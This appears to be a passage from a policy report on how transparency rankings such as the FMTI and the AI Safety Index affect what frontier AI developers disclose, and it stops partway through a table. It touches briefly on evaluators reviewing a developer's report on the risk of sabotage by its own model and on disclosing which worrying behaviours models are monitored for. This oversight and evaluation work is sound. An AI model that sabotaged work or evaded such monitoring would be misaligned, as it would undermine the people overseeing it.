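These companies released new models without repeating their earlier disclosures, though they did not erase the old information. AI21 Labs and Writer both published their emissions for the first time in 2024, during the scoring. A year and a half later, Writer still disclosed the energy and computing power used for its model, but AI21 Labs did not. A request made for the index was enough to get a company to publish the figures once, but the company could leave them out each time it released a new model.

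Even after the fall, AI21 Labs scored 41 points higher than in 2023, Amazon 27 higher and Anthropic 10 higher. Google scored one point higher, OpenAI 13 lower and Meta 23 lower. Meta and OpenAI had ranked first and second among these six companies in 2023, but ranked last and second-last in 2025.

### Why the largest developers ended up in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46, well below the three leaders and well above the three companies at the bottom. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, a ranking could lead them to disclose enough to avoid a low rank, but no more.

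The 2024 results make this explanation less convincing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon took four of the bottom five places that year. Companies that feared a low rank should have tried harder the next year, yet all four scored lower in 2025. They moved towards the middle of the table largely because weaker companies had joined the ranking and Mistral's score had fallen sharply. Anthropic did not prepare a report in 2025, although it discussed its draft scores at length with the researchers.

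These companies may instead disclose similar things because they are in similar positions. They compete at the frontier, so they say little about how they build their models. They also have large policy departments, which produce the usage rules and privacy policies that earn points elsewhere in the index. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Meta doesn't fit this explanation very well, since it matched each of the other four on fewer than 70 indicators and still finished close to them. On balance, similar circumstances explain more of the cluster than a wish to avoid last place does.

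### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024 and has since published three more. These are the overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
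| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The three leading companies all improved in the second edition, but much of the improvement came from a change in the index. The transparency domain in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) included lobbying, testimony to policymakers and company leaders' statements about catastrophic risk. The institute then rebuilt the domain around technical documents, voluntary reporting and incidents, and Anthropic's grade in it rose from a D+ to an A-. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so the higher grade added about 0.4 points to Anthropic's overall score, which rose by 0.51. Google DeepMind's gain from the same domain was larger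 than its overall rise.

The institute has kept its indicators more stable since July 2025. Over the following year, the seven companies in that edition gained an average of 0.07 points, as six rose slightly and xAI fell sharply. The scores are still noisy. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in five months, then fell to 0.47 over the next seven. DeepSeek had no safety framework in either July 2025 or July 2026, so its conduct probably changed much less than the experts' view of it.

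Grades for information sharing, the domain closest to disclosure, fell between December 2025 and July 2026 at six of the eight companies graded in both editions. They rose at the other two, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported the bad grades in the December 2025 edition under a headline that singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. By the next edition, Meta's score had risen by 0.22, while DeepSeek's had fallen by 0.55 and xAI's by 0.52. Three companies are too few to settle whether public embarrassment raises scores, but it clearly did not raise all three.

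### Who answered the survey

Companies can improve their grades by answering the institute's survey, and more of them now do. The table covers the first, second and fourth editions. xAI also answered the survey for the third.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| OpenAI | Declined | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | Pointed to public sources | No answer | Answered |
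| Google DeepMind | Pointed to public sources | No answer | Answered |
| Meta | Pointed to public sources | No answer | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | No answer |
| DeepSeek | Not in the index | No answer | No answer |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the index | Not in the index | No answer |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Not in the index | No answer |

Two of six companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in December 2024, three of seven in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and five of nine in July 2026. The institute had penalised companies that did not engage with the first survey by lowering their transparency grade one step, and it cut the survey from 85 questions to 33 in the second edition. The rise in participation could be due to the penalty, the shorter survey, or companies taking the index more seriously as the press began to cover it.

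The grade itself gave companies little incentive to answer the survey. Anthropic came first twice without completing it. xAI answered three times, never got better than a D, and then stopped. Axios named the four companies that had not responded in July 2026. Being named is a small public penalty for not responding, but xAI evidently accepted it or did not consider it.

### What happened to the institute's advice

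In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed changes that companies could make with "relatively modest effort" to improve their scores. Some of these were specific disclosures, so readers can check in the July 2026 edition whether companies made them.

| Advice in July 2025 | Company | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic | Published |
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Google DeepMind | Not published, but described in the survey |
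| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Meta | Not published, but described in the survey |
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | xAI | Not published, but partly described in the December 2025 survey |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai | Not published |
| Publish a safety framework | DeepSeek | Not published |
| Strengthen the draft safety framework | xAI | Updated, but the grade fell from D+ to D |
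| Publish a concrete plan for controlling future systems | All | Experts found no explicit strategy even at the top three |

One company out of four published its whistleblowing policy, and neither of the two without a safety framework produced one. This was a weak response to advice that the institute had chosen for being easy to follow. The company that published its policy may also have been responding to other people who were asking for the same thing.

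A whistleblowing policy tells staff how to report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. It matters for safety because employees may be the first to notice that a model is dangerous or that the company has broken its own rules. OpenAI was the first of these companies to publish one. According to the institute, it did so only after journalists had revealed the restrictive agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company. The web address of an early version contains the date October 2024, two months before the first AI Safety Index came out, so OpenAI's policy can't be credited to the index.

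Anthropic's case is less clear. It had no public whistleblowing policy when the institute advised it to publish one in July 2025, but it had one by July 2026. In between, California enacted SB 53, a frontier AI law that protects whistleblowers and requires an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. It also signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which suggests publishing such a policy online as one way to make it available to staff. The versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies that the Future of Life Institute examined in 2026 both date from early that year, after California passed its law.

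The law explains why Anthropic needed a reporting channel, but the provisions the institute cites do not require a company to publish its policy. The published text also does not appear to be copied from the law, which requires monthly updates to the person who reported the concern, because the institute's assessors gave Anthropic's policy no points for a feedback deadline. The index may therefore have had some influence on the decision to publish. It is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the same advice and did not follow it.

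Google DeepMind and Meta gave details of their policies in their 2026 survey answers, which the institute published. Google's details scored 5.6 out of 10 for quality, about the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's published policies, so a weak policy was probably not Google's reason for keeping it private. As with the FMTI, a poor mark for not publishing had not led the companies to disclose this information, but a direct question did.

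Some companies have also skipped disclosures that would easily have earned them points. A system prompt is the instructions a developer gives its model before a user types anything. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, also before the first index. The institute has scored companies on disclosing their system prompts since July 2025, and a year later OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still disclosed nothing about theirs.

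### Safety frameworks and the promise that came before the index

In December 2024, the institute's experts gave Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI an F for safety frameworks because the companies had not published any. By July 2025, Meta had produced one and xAI had produced a draft. Other events in that period may also have prompted them, so the timing alone is not good evidence that the index worked.

But all three companies had already promised to publish frameworks. Sixteen companies made that commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the first index, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Seven of them, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, had never appeared in the AI Safety Index. These seven are a rough control group, and they show that companies were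 publishing frameworks without any grade from the institute. Zhipu AI signed the commitment, got the F and was directly advised to publish, but still had no framework in July 2026.

Regulation seems to have influenced later changes to the frameworks more than grades did. The Future of Life Institute itself says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers. The European code lists this among the risks developers should address, and Wan and colleagues take the addition as evidence that the code shaped what Google disclosed.

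These dates rule out the explanation that a company wrote a framework because it was ashamed of getting an F. The institute could still have had an indirect influence, for example if lawmakers or the people who drafted the code had read its reports.

### Higher marks for weaker promises

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hold the top four places in the July 2026 index. In the same report, the institute says all four have weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approach dangerous limits. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if necessary, but now says it will consider a pause depending on what its competitors do. One of the experts wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

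Anthropic's grade for its safety framework nevertheless rose from a C+ to a B- in that edition, and Meta's rose from a D+ to a C-. OpenAI's stayed at a C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell. The experts credited Anthropic for its detailed definitions, thresholds and threat scenarios, and for its plans for outside review. They might well have graded it higher still if it had kept the promise to pause. But a reader who looked only at the grades would conclude that Anthropic's framework had improved, and would not learn that the company had withdrawn one of its most important commitments.

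Under any ranking that rewards detail, a company could gain more points for writing a longer and clearer document than it loses for promising less in it. Anthropic also stayed first by a wide margin despite its retreat. Every competitor below it had made the same kind of retreat or promised little to begin with, so a relative ranking could not show that Anthropic's commitments had weakened.

### Promises to the White House

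The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 offer another measure of follow-through. Companies signed them in July and September, just before the first FMTI. One was to protect their model weights, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Wan and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues of how far 16 companies had kept these commitments. The promise to secure model weights had the least public evidence behind it. By the end of 2024, more than a year after the signing, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about how they were securing their weights. They may have been protecting them, but outsiders could not tell.

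The 2025 FMTI included an indicator on the same subject, and eight of its 13 companies satisfied it. The increase from five of 16 to eight of 13 does not measure progress, because the two figures cover different companies and are based on different tests. But Wan and colleagues report that some of the companies made new disclosures because of the index. In this case, the index led companies to report on a safety promise that they had left undocumented. Anthropic and Google both earned the point, although both have given security as a reason for withholding other information.

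### How much credit the rankings deserve

The evidence that rankings prompted disclosure is strongest for facts that first appeared in the rankings' own reports and surveys, such as the energy figures in 2024, the new statements about securing model weights in 2025, and the details of Google DeepMind's and Meta's whistleblowing policies in 2026. Each disclosure answered a specific question, and the company had no obvious other reason to publish the information at that time. However, nobody has sent the same questions to similar companies and published their answers without a score, so the evidence can't separate the effect of ranking companies from the effect of asking them questions.

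The AI Safety Index may have contributed to Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, but the new law and the European code could also explain it. The same goes for Meta's better grades in 2026. The index did not contribute to OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, and it probably contributed little to the first safety frameworks at Meta and xAI.

The evidence that published scores keep developers disclosing the same information is even weaker. AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports for the 2025 FMTI and left out facts they had disclosed the year before, although they knew the researchers would note the omissions and publish the result.

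## Which information competitive secrecy keeps out of reach

When AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI stopped disclosing the kinds of facts they had published a year earlier, they gave up points they knew how to earn. They may have decided the information was worth more to them as a secret. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s. Their first, surprising result was that, in the simplest case, almost every company is better off telling its customers what it knows than keeping it secret.

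### Why silence looks like bad news

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), reached this result separately. Suppose that every company has tested its product and that the results are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A company can publish its true result or say nothing, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every company stayed silent, buyers would expect 50, so any company with a result above 50 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then know that the silent companies averaged 25, and those above 25 would publish too. The same reasoning applies at 12.5 and below, until only the company with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing. Buyers can therefore assume that a silent company has the worst result.

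The argument assumes that companies lose nothing by publishing and can't lie about their results. It also assumes that buyers know when a company has a result and notice when it fails to publish one. A ranking helps buyers notice, because it scores a blank answer as zero, as a sceptical buyer would, and puts that zero next to rivals' scores. But it can't establish whether a developer that left an answer blank ever ran the test, and it doesn't reduce what developers lose by publishing.

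Robert Verrecchia added the cost of publishing in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). He showed that when rivals can use what a company reveals, disclosure stops at a threshold. In the example above, let *c* be the cost of publishing and *t* the threshold. Companies with results below *t* stay silent, so buyers expect a silent company to have a result of *t* ÷ 2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

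t − c = t ÷ 2, so t = 2c

If publishing costs 10, companies with results below 20 stay silent. If it costs 30, companies below 60 stay silent, including some with above-average results. At 50 or more, nobody publishes. Silence no longer proves that a company has a terrible result, because the company may be keeping a decent one from its competitors.

### What more publicity can buy

In a ranking, the reward for disclosing an item is points. A company should disclose when:

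points for the item × value of a point > cost of disclosing the item

A point is worth whatever the company expects to gain from a slightly better score, such as easier hiring or less suspicion from regulators. The costs of disclosure include the proprietary cost, which is what the company loses because rivals can use the information.

A ranking might award a company one point each for disclosing its whistleblowing policy, the results of its dangerous-capability tests, and its training compute. The tests check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Training compute is the amount of computing power used to train the model, and knowing it helps rivals work out how the developer got its results. The table below uses invented figures to show what the company gains or loses by disclosing each item.

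| Item | Cost of disclosing | Net gain if a point is worth $100,000 | Net gain if publicity doubles that to $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policy | $50,000 | +$50,000 | +$150,000 |
| Dangerous-capability results | $150,000 | -$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Training compute | $5 million | -$4.9 million | -$4.8 million |

Doubling the value of a point changes the company's decision only on the test results. The company would have published the whistleblowing policy anyway, and it would not reveal its training compute unless a point were worth more than $5 million. In general, doubling the value of a point leads the company to disclose only the additional items that cost between one and two times the point's old value.

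The organisers could instead make training compute worth more than 25 points, which would be enough at the doubled value. But then the score would largely measure openness about compute, which is a strange thing for a safety ranking to reward so heavily. A company can also raise its total by disclosing items that are easier to disclose while keeping the commercially sensitive ones secret.

The example also suggests that a blank answer is more informative when a company has little commercial reason to withhold the information. Publishing a whistleblowing policy gives rivals almost nothing, so a company that withholds one probably has a weak policy or doesn't care about the issue. Nearly every leading developer has a commercial reason to keep its training compute secret, so readers can infer little about any of them from a blank there.

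Actual developers have been more secretive about the low-risk item than we would expect from the example. Of the four that the Future of Life Institute advised to publish their whistleblowing policies, only Anthropic did so within a year. Either the other three care very little about a point in the AI Safety Index, or they see drawbacks to publishing that outsiders don't. More publicity would help in the first case but might not in the second.

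### Where developers disclose least

If developers withhold information because competitors could use it, they should disclose the least about what rivals could copy and more about risks and safeguards. The table offers a rough test, using the share of 2025 FMTI indicators that companies satisfied on each topic. The middle column averages the scores of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

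| Topic | All 13 companies | Five large developers | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its training data | 31% | 23% | 100% |
| Size and content of the training data | 15% | 4% | 100% |
| Computing power, including its environmental effects | 26% | 9% | 100% |
| Usage data | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| Impact: who uses the model and for what | 29% | 17% | 86% |
| Risks | 32% | 40% | 100% |
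| Safeguards built into the model | 37% | 52% | 80% |

The five large developers fit the prediction well. They satisfied about half of the indicators on safeguards and less than a tenth of those on computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored zero on computing power, 60% on risks and 80% on safeguards. Wan and colleagues also found that developers said the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. The only fact about computing that most companies disclosed was who provided it, which is of little use to a rival.

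Competitive secrecy doesn't explain some of the other companies' scores. Alibaba and xAI scored zero on both risks and safeguards, although each earned a point for computing power. A list of the risks a developer has considered would hardly help a competitor, so these companies must have had another reason for disclosing nothing, or had nothing to report. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could expose a developer to lawsuits, whereas publishing what a model can do helps to sell it.

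IBM satisfied every indicator on data and computing, which seems to contradict the theory. It disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final run of the main training stage. Writer gave a figure of $7–8 million for its own model. Wan and colleagues conclude that the market does not force developers to be secretive and that much depends on each company's choice. That is partly right, but IBM and Writer also have different incentives from the leading developers. They sell to businesses that want to know what they are buying, so they gain more from each point, and a company spending far more would learn little from how a $10 million model was made. DeepSeek is a better counterexample because it competes with the leading developers, yet it disclosed its hardware, the length of its final training run and how it divided computing power among its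 teams.

Secrecy only partly explains the low scores on usage and impact. Usage figures can reveal market share and important customers, but developers that sell to other businesses often don't know how much those businesses use a model, or for what. Google said that some downstream effects were hard to measure. Anthropic satisfied 60% of the usage indicators and had published an analysis of a million conversations with its model. A developer can therefore describe usage in some detail without naming its customers.

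Disclosing training data carries legal as well as competitive risks. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, and a list of sources could help other copyright holders bring claims. Developers other than IBM left out their licensing deals, even though the press had reported many of them. Naming a deal that the press has already reported reveals nothing new to competitors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* states the general principle that a developer can publish what its competitors already know with little or no harm to its competitive position.

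### How little Taiwan's ranking threatened trade secrets

Disclosing most of the information the IDTRS covered did companies little competitive harm. The law already required them and their rivals to publish the information behind about 60% of the items, so the ranking added no further harm for those items.

Disclosing many of the other items also gave competitors little help. Translating the financial statements into English costs money, but it tells competitors nothing they could not read in Chinese. Dividend policy and auditors' fees concern a company's finances, not how it makes its products. None of the areas the ranking covered was designed to reveal a chipmaker's production methods.

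Forecasts and the names of major customers were more sensitive. But where a company could replace a customer's name with a code, investors could still see that the company depended on one buyer for, say, 40% of its sales, without rivals learning whom to approach.

By contrast, much of the FMTI concerns what goes into a model, and the law required developers to disclose very little of that information when Wan and colleagues did their scoring. Taiwan's experience therefore helps predict what developers will do about items like a whistleblowing policy, but it is little help on training data or compute, because the exchange never asked companies for anything comparable.

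### xAI's lawsuit over training data

A California law, AB 2013, now requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the data's sources and size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. xAI sued three days before the first deadline, 1 January 2026. The company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025). It argues that the law is too vague, and that the state would be forcing it to speak and taking its trade secrets unconstitutionally.

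In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes him criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. To win on trade secrets, xAI had to show that the law covered information that was valuable because others didn't know it. PPC Land reports that the judge found this part of its case too abstract. On appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November.

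Other developers' disclosures weaken xAI's case, at least for summaries this general. Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs, as the legal commentator Julius Hattingh notes, and xAI has posted one too. OpenAI groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data (data that models generate), and says that collection began around 2018. A competitor learns almost nothing from this, and neither does an illustrator who wants to know whether OpenAI used a particular drawing. xAI would have a much better argument against the FMTI, whose criteria include disclosing the five largest sources of each kind of data.

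Training data can also matter for safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain material is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and that outsiders need data transparency to know whether a developer has done so. That is a good reason to ask about the removal, but doing so doesn't require a full list of sources. Rankers could ask whether the developer filtered out such material and how it checked the result.

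Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the ruling could nullify disclosure laws beyond those on training data. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the same court recently let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks.

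If California lost, a private organisation could still give xAI a zero, because the First Amendment restricts only governments. But the mandatory disclosures would become voluntary, and developers would again decide whether each one was worth making.

### Evidence that only an evaluator saw

A developer may let an outsider examine its secrets but not publish them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used Anthropic's internal data for its November 2026 study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

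That reason is plausible because competitors would want to know what speeds up Anthropic's research. It combines a commercial motive, protecting Anthropic's advantage, with a safety motive, since faster progress elsewhere could make AI more dangerous for everyone. A reader of the redacted version can't tell how much each motive counted. But the redactions did not hide METR's conclusion, and METR also said that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. This suggests that Anthropic's main aim was not to avoid embarrassment.

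In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the August report for including alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Ordinary readers had no way to check that. METR could check part of it because it had seen internal data.

An evaluator also depends on what a company's staff feel free to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was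 the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. Either way, employees elsewhere in the company may now be unsure how much they can tell an evaluator, which would probably lead them to say less. A developer could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a written agreement with the evaluator on which staff may discuss which subjects.

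### Telling the reasons for secrecy apart

Developers withhold information to protect it from rivals, prevent misuse, limit their legal liability or avoid embarrassment. A ranking's organisers should treat these reasons differently, because a secret that protects the public deserves more respect than one that protects a company's image. But a company that wants to avoid embarrassment has an incentive to cite rivals or misuse instead. The best way to check is to offer the company a form of disclosure that would remove its stated worry and see whether it accepts.

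| Stated reason | What the company should still accept | What would cast doubt on the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals could use it | Showing it to an evaluator who does not compete with the company, or publishing it once it is out of date | Close competitors already publish the same thing |
| Criminals could use it | Publishing the result of a test without the method, and privately warning rivals whose models have the same weakness | The details are already public, or are no help in causing harm |
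| It could lead to lawsuits | Publishing it once the legal risk has passed | The company faces no plausible claim on the subject |
| It would look bad | Little that reveals the result, so companies seldom give this reason | The company has published equally bad results before |

Embarrassment is easiest to detect as a motive for secrecy when a developer decides whether to publish a test's results before anyone knows them. A developer that agrees in advance to publish the results, whatever they are, probably isn't hiding bad news. If it publishes good results and cites security concerns only when the results are bad, embarrassment is the likelier explanation. A pattern like this over several models is much stronger evidence than a single refusal.

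If legal worries drive secrecy, companies should be most secretive about the subjects they are sued over. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that in one copyright case, Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues over a period of 17 years as training material, a number the judge called "rather fanciful". Courts can keep trade secrets under seal, so fear of rivals is a poor explanation for being slow to give a judge information. Poor record-keeping could also explain the slowness, however, and the judge's doubt is not a finding that Meta hid anything.

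Companies' stated reasons for withholding information are useful only if they are specific. Anthropic told the FMTI's researchers the same thing on 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary and kept secret "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". That reply covers too many different subjects for anyone to test. Google sometimes gave a reason specific to the item, which an outside expert could examine. On training data, it cited poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer will collect it. On environmental effects, it said the industry lacked a standard method of measurement.

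Google also argued that the amount of computing power becomes more revealing when combined with a model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data. If so, how much it harms a company to disclose one item depends on what else the company has disclosed. The simple rule above does not account for this. Organisers could ask developers only for whichever of these facts matters most to safety.

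### Ways around a secret

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* addresses developers' objections to disclosing information about their internal models. It usually proposes that developers publish a summary and give the details in confidence to a regulator or a trusted evaluator.

When disclosing information in full would harm a developer competitively, the developer can publish a summary and withhold the sensitive details. The paper says a developer can publish a normalised figure for how it divides its computing power, such as a proportion, and keep the raw amounts private. This responds to the objection that such figures would reveal the developer's strategy and could push rivals into a race. Anthropic has already said that its Mythos Preview model made its staff about four times as productive on average, without publishing the underlying details. Developers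 can also tell auditors which models belong to the same family, then tell the public after a short delay.

The danger is that the summary becomes as vague as the ones California now gets. Taiwan's code for customers' names avoided this by hiding only the name. The paper's four highest priorities are similar, in that none of them requires a developer to reveal its training data or total computing power:

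- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors its models for, and what it will do if it finds them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- which safeguards it applies to the internal models
- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

Redaction works better when an outside reviewer has read the redacted text. METR (2026) had the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and discussed the redactions in its review. METR could not do this for a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, because that section had no redactions. It did rely heavily on evidence that was not public, including a survey of how staff used the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether leaving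 this evidence out was appropriate. A developer can therefore avoid scrutiny of its redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the report entirely. To prevent this, a ranking could require developers to list all the evidence they relied on and withheld, with a reason for each item.

An evaluator with confidential access can also publish a judgement without the data behind it. METR (2026) found that the same section did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, so readers learned what was wrong with the evidence without seeing it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. This makes it more realistic that an evaluator could see the secret material and publish only a score for each company.

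Confidentiality helps less when the information is embarrassing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that regulators may still dislike what they see, and suggests that evaluators can keep their reviews confidential to encourage developers to be more open. A private review may well improve safety, but a ranking can't use it, because a ranking only has an effect if the company's grade is public. Publishing the score alone is a reasonable compromise. Its main weakness is that readers must trust an evaluator who needs the company's permission to return next year. Readers could trust the score more easily if a second evaluator independently scored the same evidence.

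The paper also considers the objection that developers might look less hard for problems if they had to publish what they found. A ranking can reduce this danger by giving the point for running a test and reporting it, whatever the result. Developers can also understate their risks when nobody can check. The paper argues that they have little incentive to mislead, because published statements leave a record that regulators can use later. This is only mildly reassuring, since the record matters only if someone eventually learns the truth.

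The remaining option is for all rivals to disclose at once. Suppose the developer that would lose $5 million by revealing its training compute would gain $4.9 million from learning its rivals' figures. If everyone disclosed together, its net cost would be only $100,000, and a point worth $200,000 would persuade it. But each company would do better still by reading the others' figures and withholding its own. The organisers would therefore have to collect the figures in confidence and publish them only when every company had submitted. A law can achieve much the same with a common deadline, as California's did.

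Even if companies were asked to disclose simultaneously, the one with the most advanced methods might refuse, because its rivals would learn more from it than it would from them. Developers outside the ranking would see everyone's figures without disclosing their own. Simultaneous disclosure might ease embarrassment if all the companies turned out to have the same weakness, but it offers no protection against misuse, since criminals could read the figures too.

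## Who has to act on a ranking for it to matter

A developer that could publish something cheaply may still leave it out unless a low score would cost it more. The score itself takes nothing from the company. Any loss comes from people who see the ranking and then treat the company differently. For one audience, a rough estimate is:

loss from a lower score = money at stake × share that sees the ranking × share of those who act on it

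Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from business customers. If 5% of that revenue comes from customers who have seen the ranking, and they would move 2% of their business elsewhere after a one-grade drop, the developer would lose $2 million a year. These figures are invented, but they show why even a powerful audience has no effect if it hasn't seen the ranking or has no practical way to react.

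### Investors and the exchange in Taiwan

Taiwan's exchange expected investors to pay more for the shares of transparent companies. Executives who owned shares would then have a personal reason to improve a poor grade. The market studies offer mixed evidence that any of this happened.

The exchange had more direct power over companies. It administered the listing rules and could suspend trading in a company's shares, and the regulator behind it could make a voluntary disclosure legally required. The IDTRS did not use these powers to punish low grades. But an executive who got a list of missing disclosures from the exchange's evaluators had reason to take it seriously, whether or not any investor read the grade. That could explain why ranked companies' accounts improved in 2003, before the SFI had published any results. This is a conjecture, because the studies don't separate fear of the exchange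 from fear of investors.

Taiwan later made part of the investors' reaction automatic. In 2015 the exchange launched the Corporate Governance 100 Index, a share index that admits only companies from the top 20% of the new evaluation. A fund that tracks the index has to sell its shares in any company that drops out, even if the fund's customers don't know about the evaluation. No fund is known to use an AI safety ranking in this way.

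### Customers, users, staff and insurers

Business customers can switch suppliers and demand information before they sign a contract. Customers' questions led some developers to take part in the FMTI, but there is no public evidence that a customer has chosen or dropped a developer because of its ranking. Large customers also have less need for a public score because they can send developers their own questions and get private answers.

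One very large customer has acted against a developer because of its safety policy. Anthropic, which has come first in every edition of the AI Safety Index, sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The ranking played no known part in this, but the dispute shows that a developer can lose business over the kind of caution that a safety ranking rewards.

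Consumers can switch chatbots far more easily than patients in Wisconsin could change hospitals, but there is no evidence that a ranking has led them to do so. They also have less reason to switch, because the risks that safety frameworks cover fall on everyone, and users gain little by leaving unless many others do too. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant is less likely to get food poisoning, but someone who avoids a carelessly tested AI model is no safer from a biological weapon that a stranger builds with its help.

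Staff are a more promising audience because developers compete for a small number of researchers. Staff have also shown that they will take a public position on safety. The Office of Rep. Whitesides reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement in July 2026 called Pacing the Frontier. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. A bill to monitor AI systems that improve themselves is a direct response to the statement. However, the signatories addressed the government, and there is no evidence that a low rank has led anyone to resign or turn down a job. Researchers inside a company also know things about its precautions that they could not learn from a ranking.

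Insurers could charge careless developers more. Some have instead limited their exposure. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI. No insurer is publicly known to set premiums by a developer's FMTI score or AI Safety Index grade. Like a large customer, an insurer can ask its own questions before it agrees to cover anything.

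### What a stock-market listing changes

Until recently, most of the leading developers were private companies, so stock-market investors could not act on their rankings, but that is changing. The table covers the nine developers in the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

| Developer | Connection to the stock market |
|---|---|
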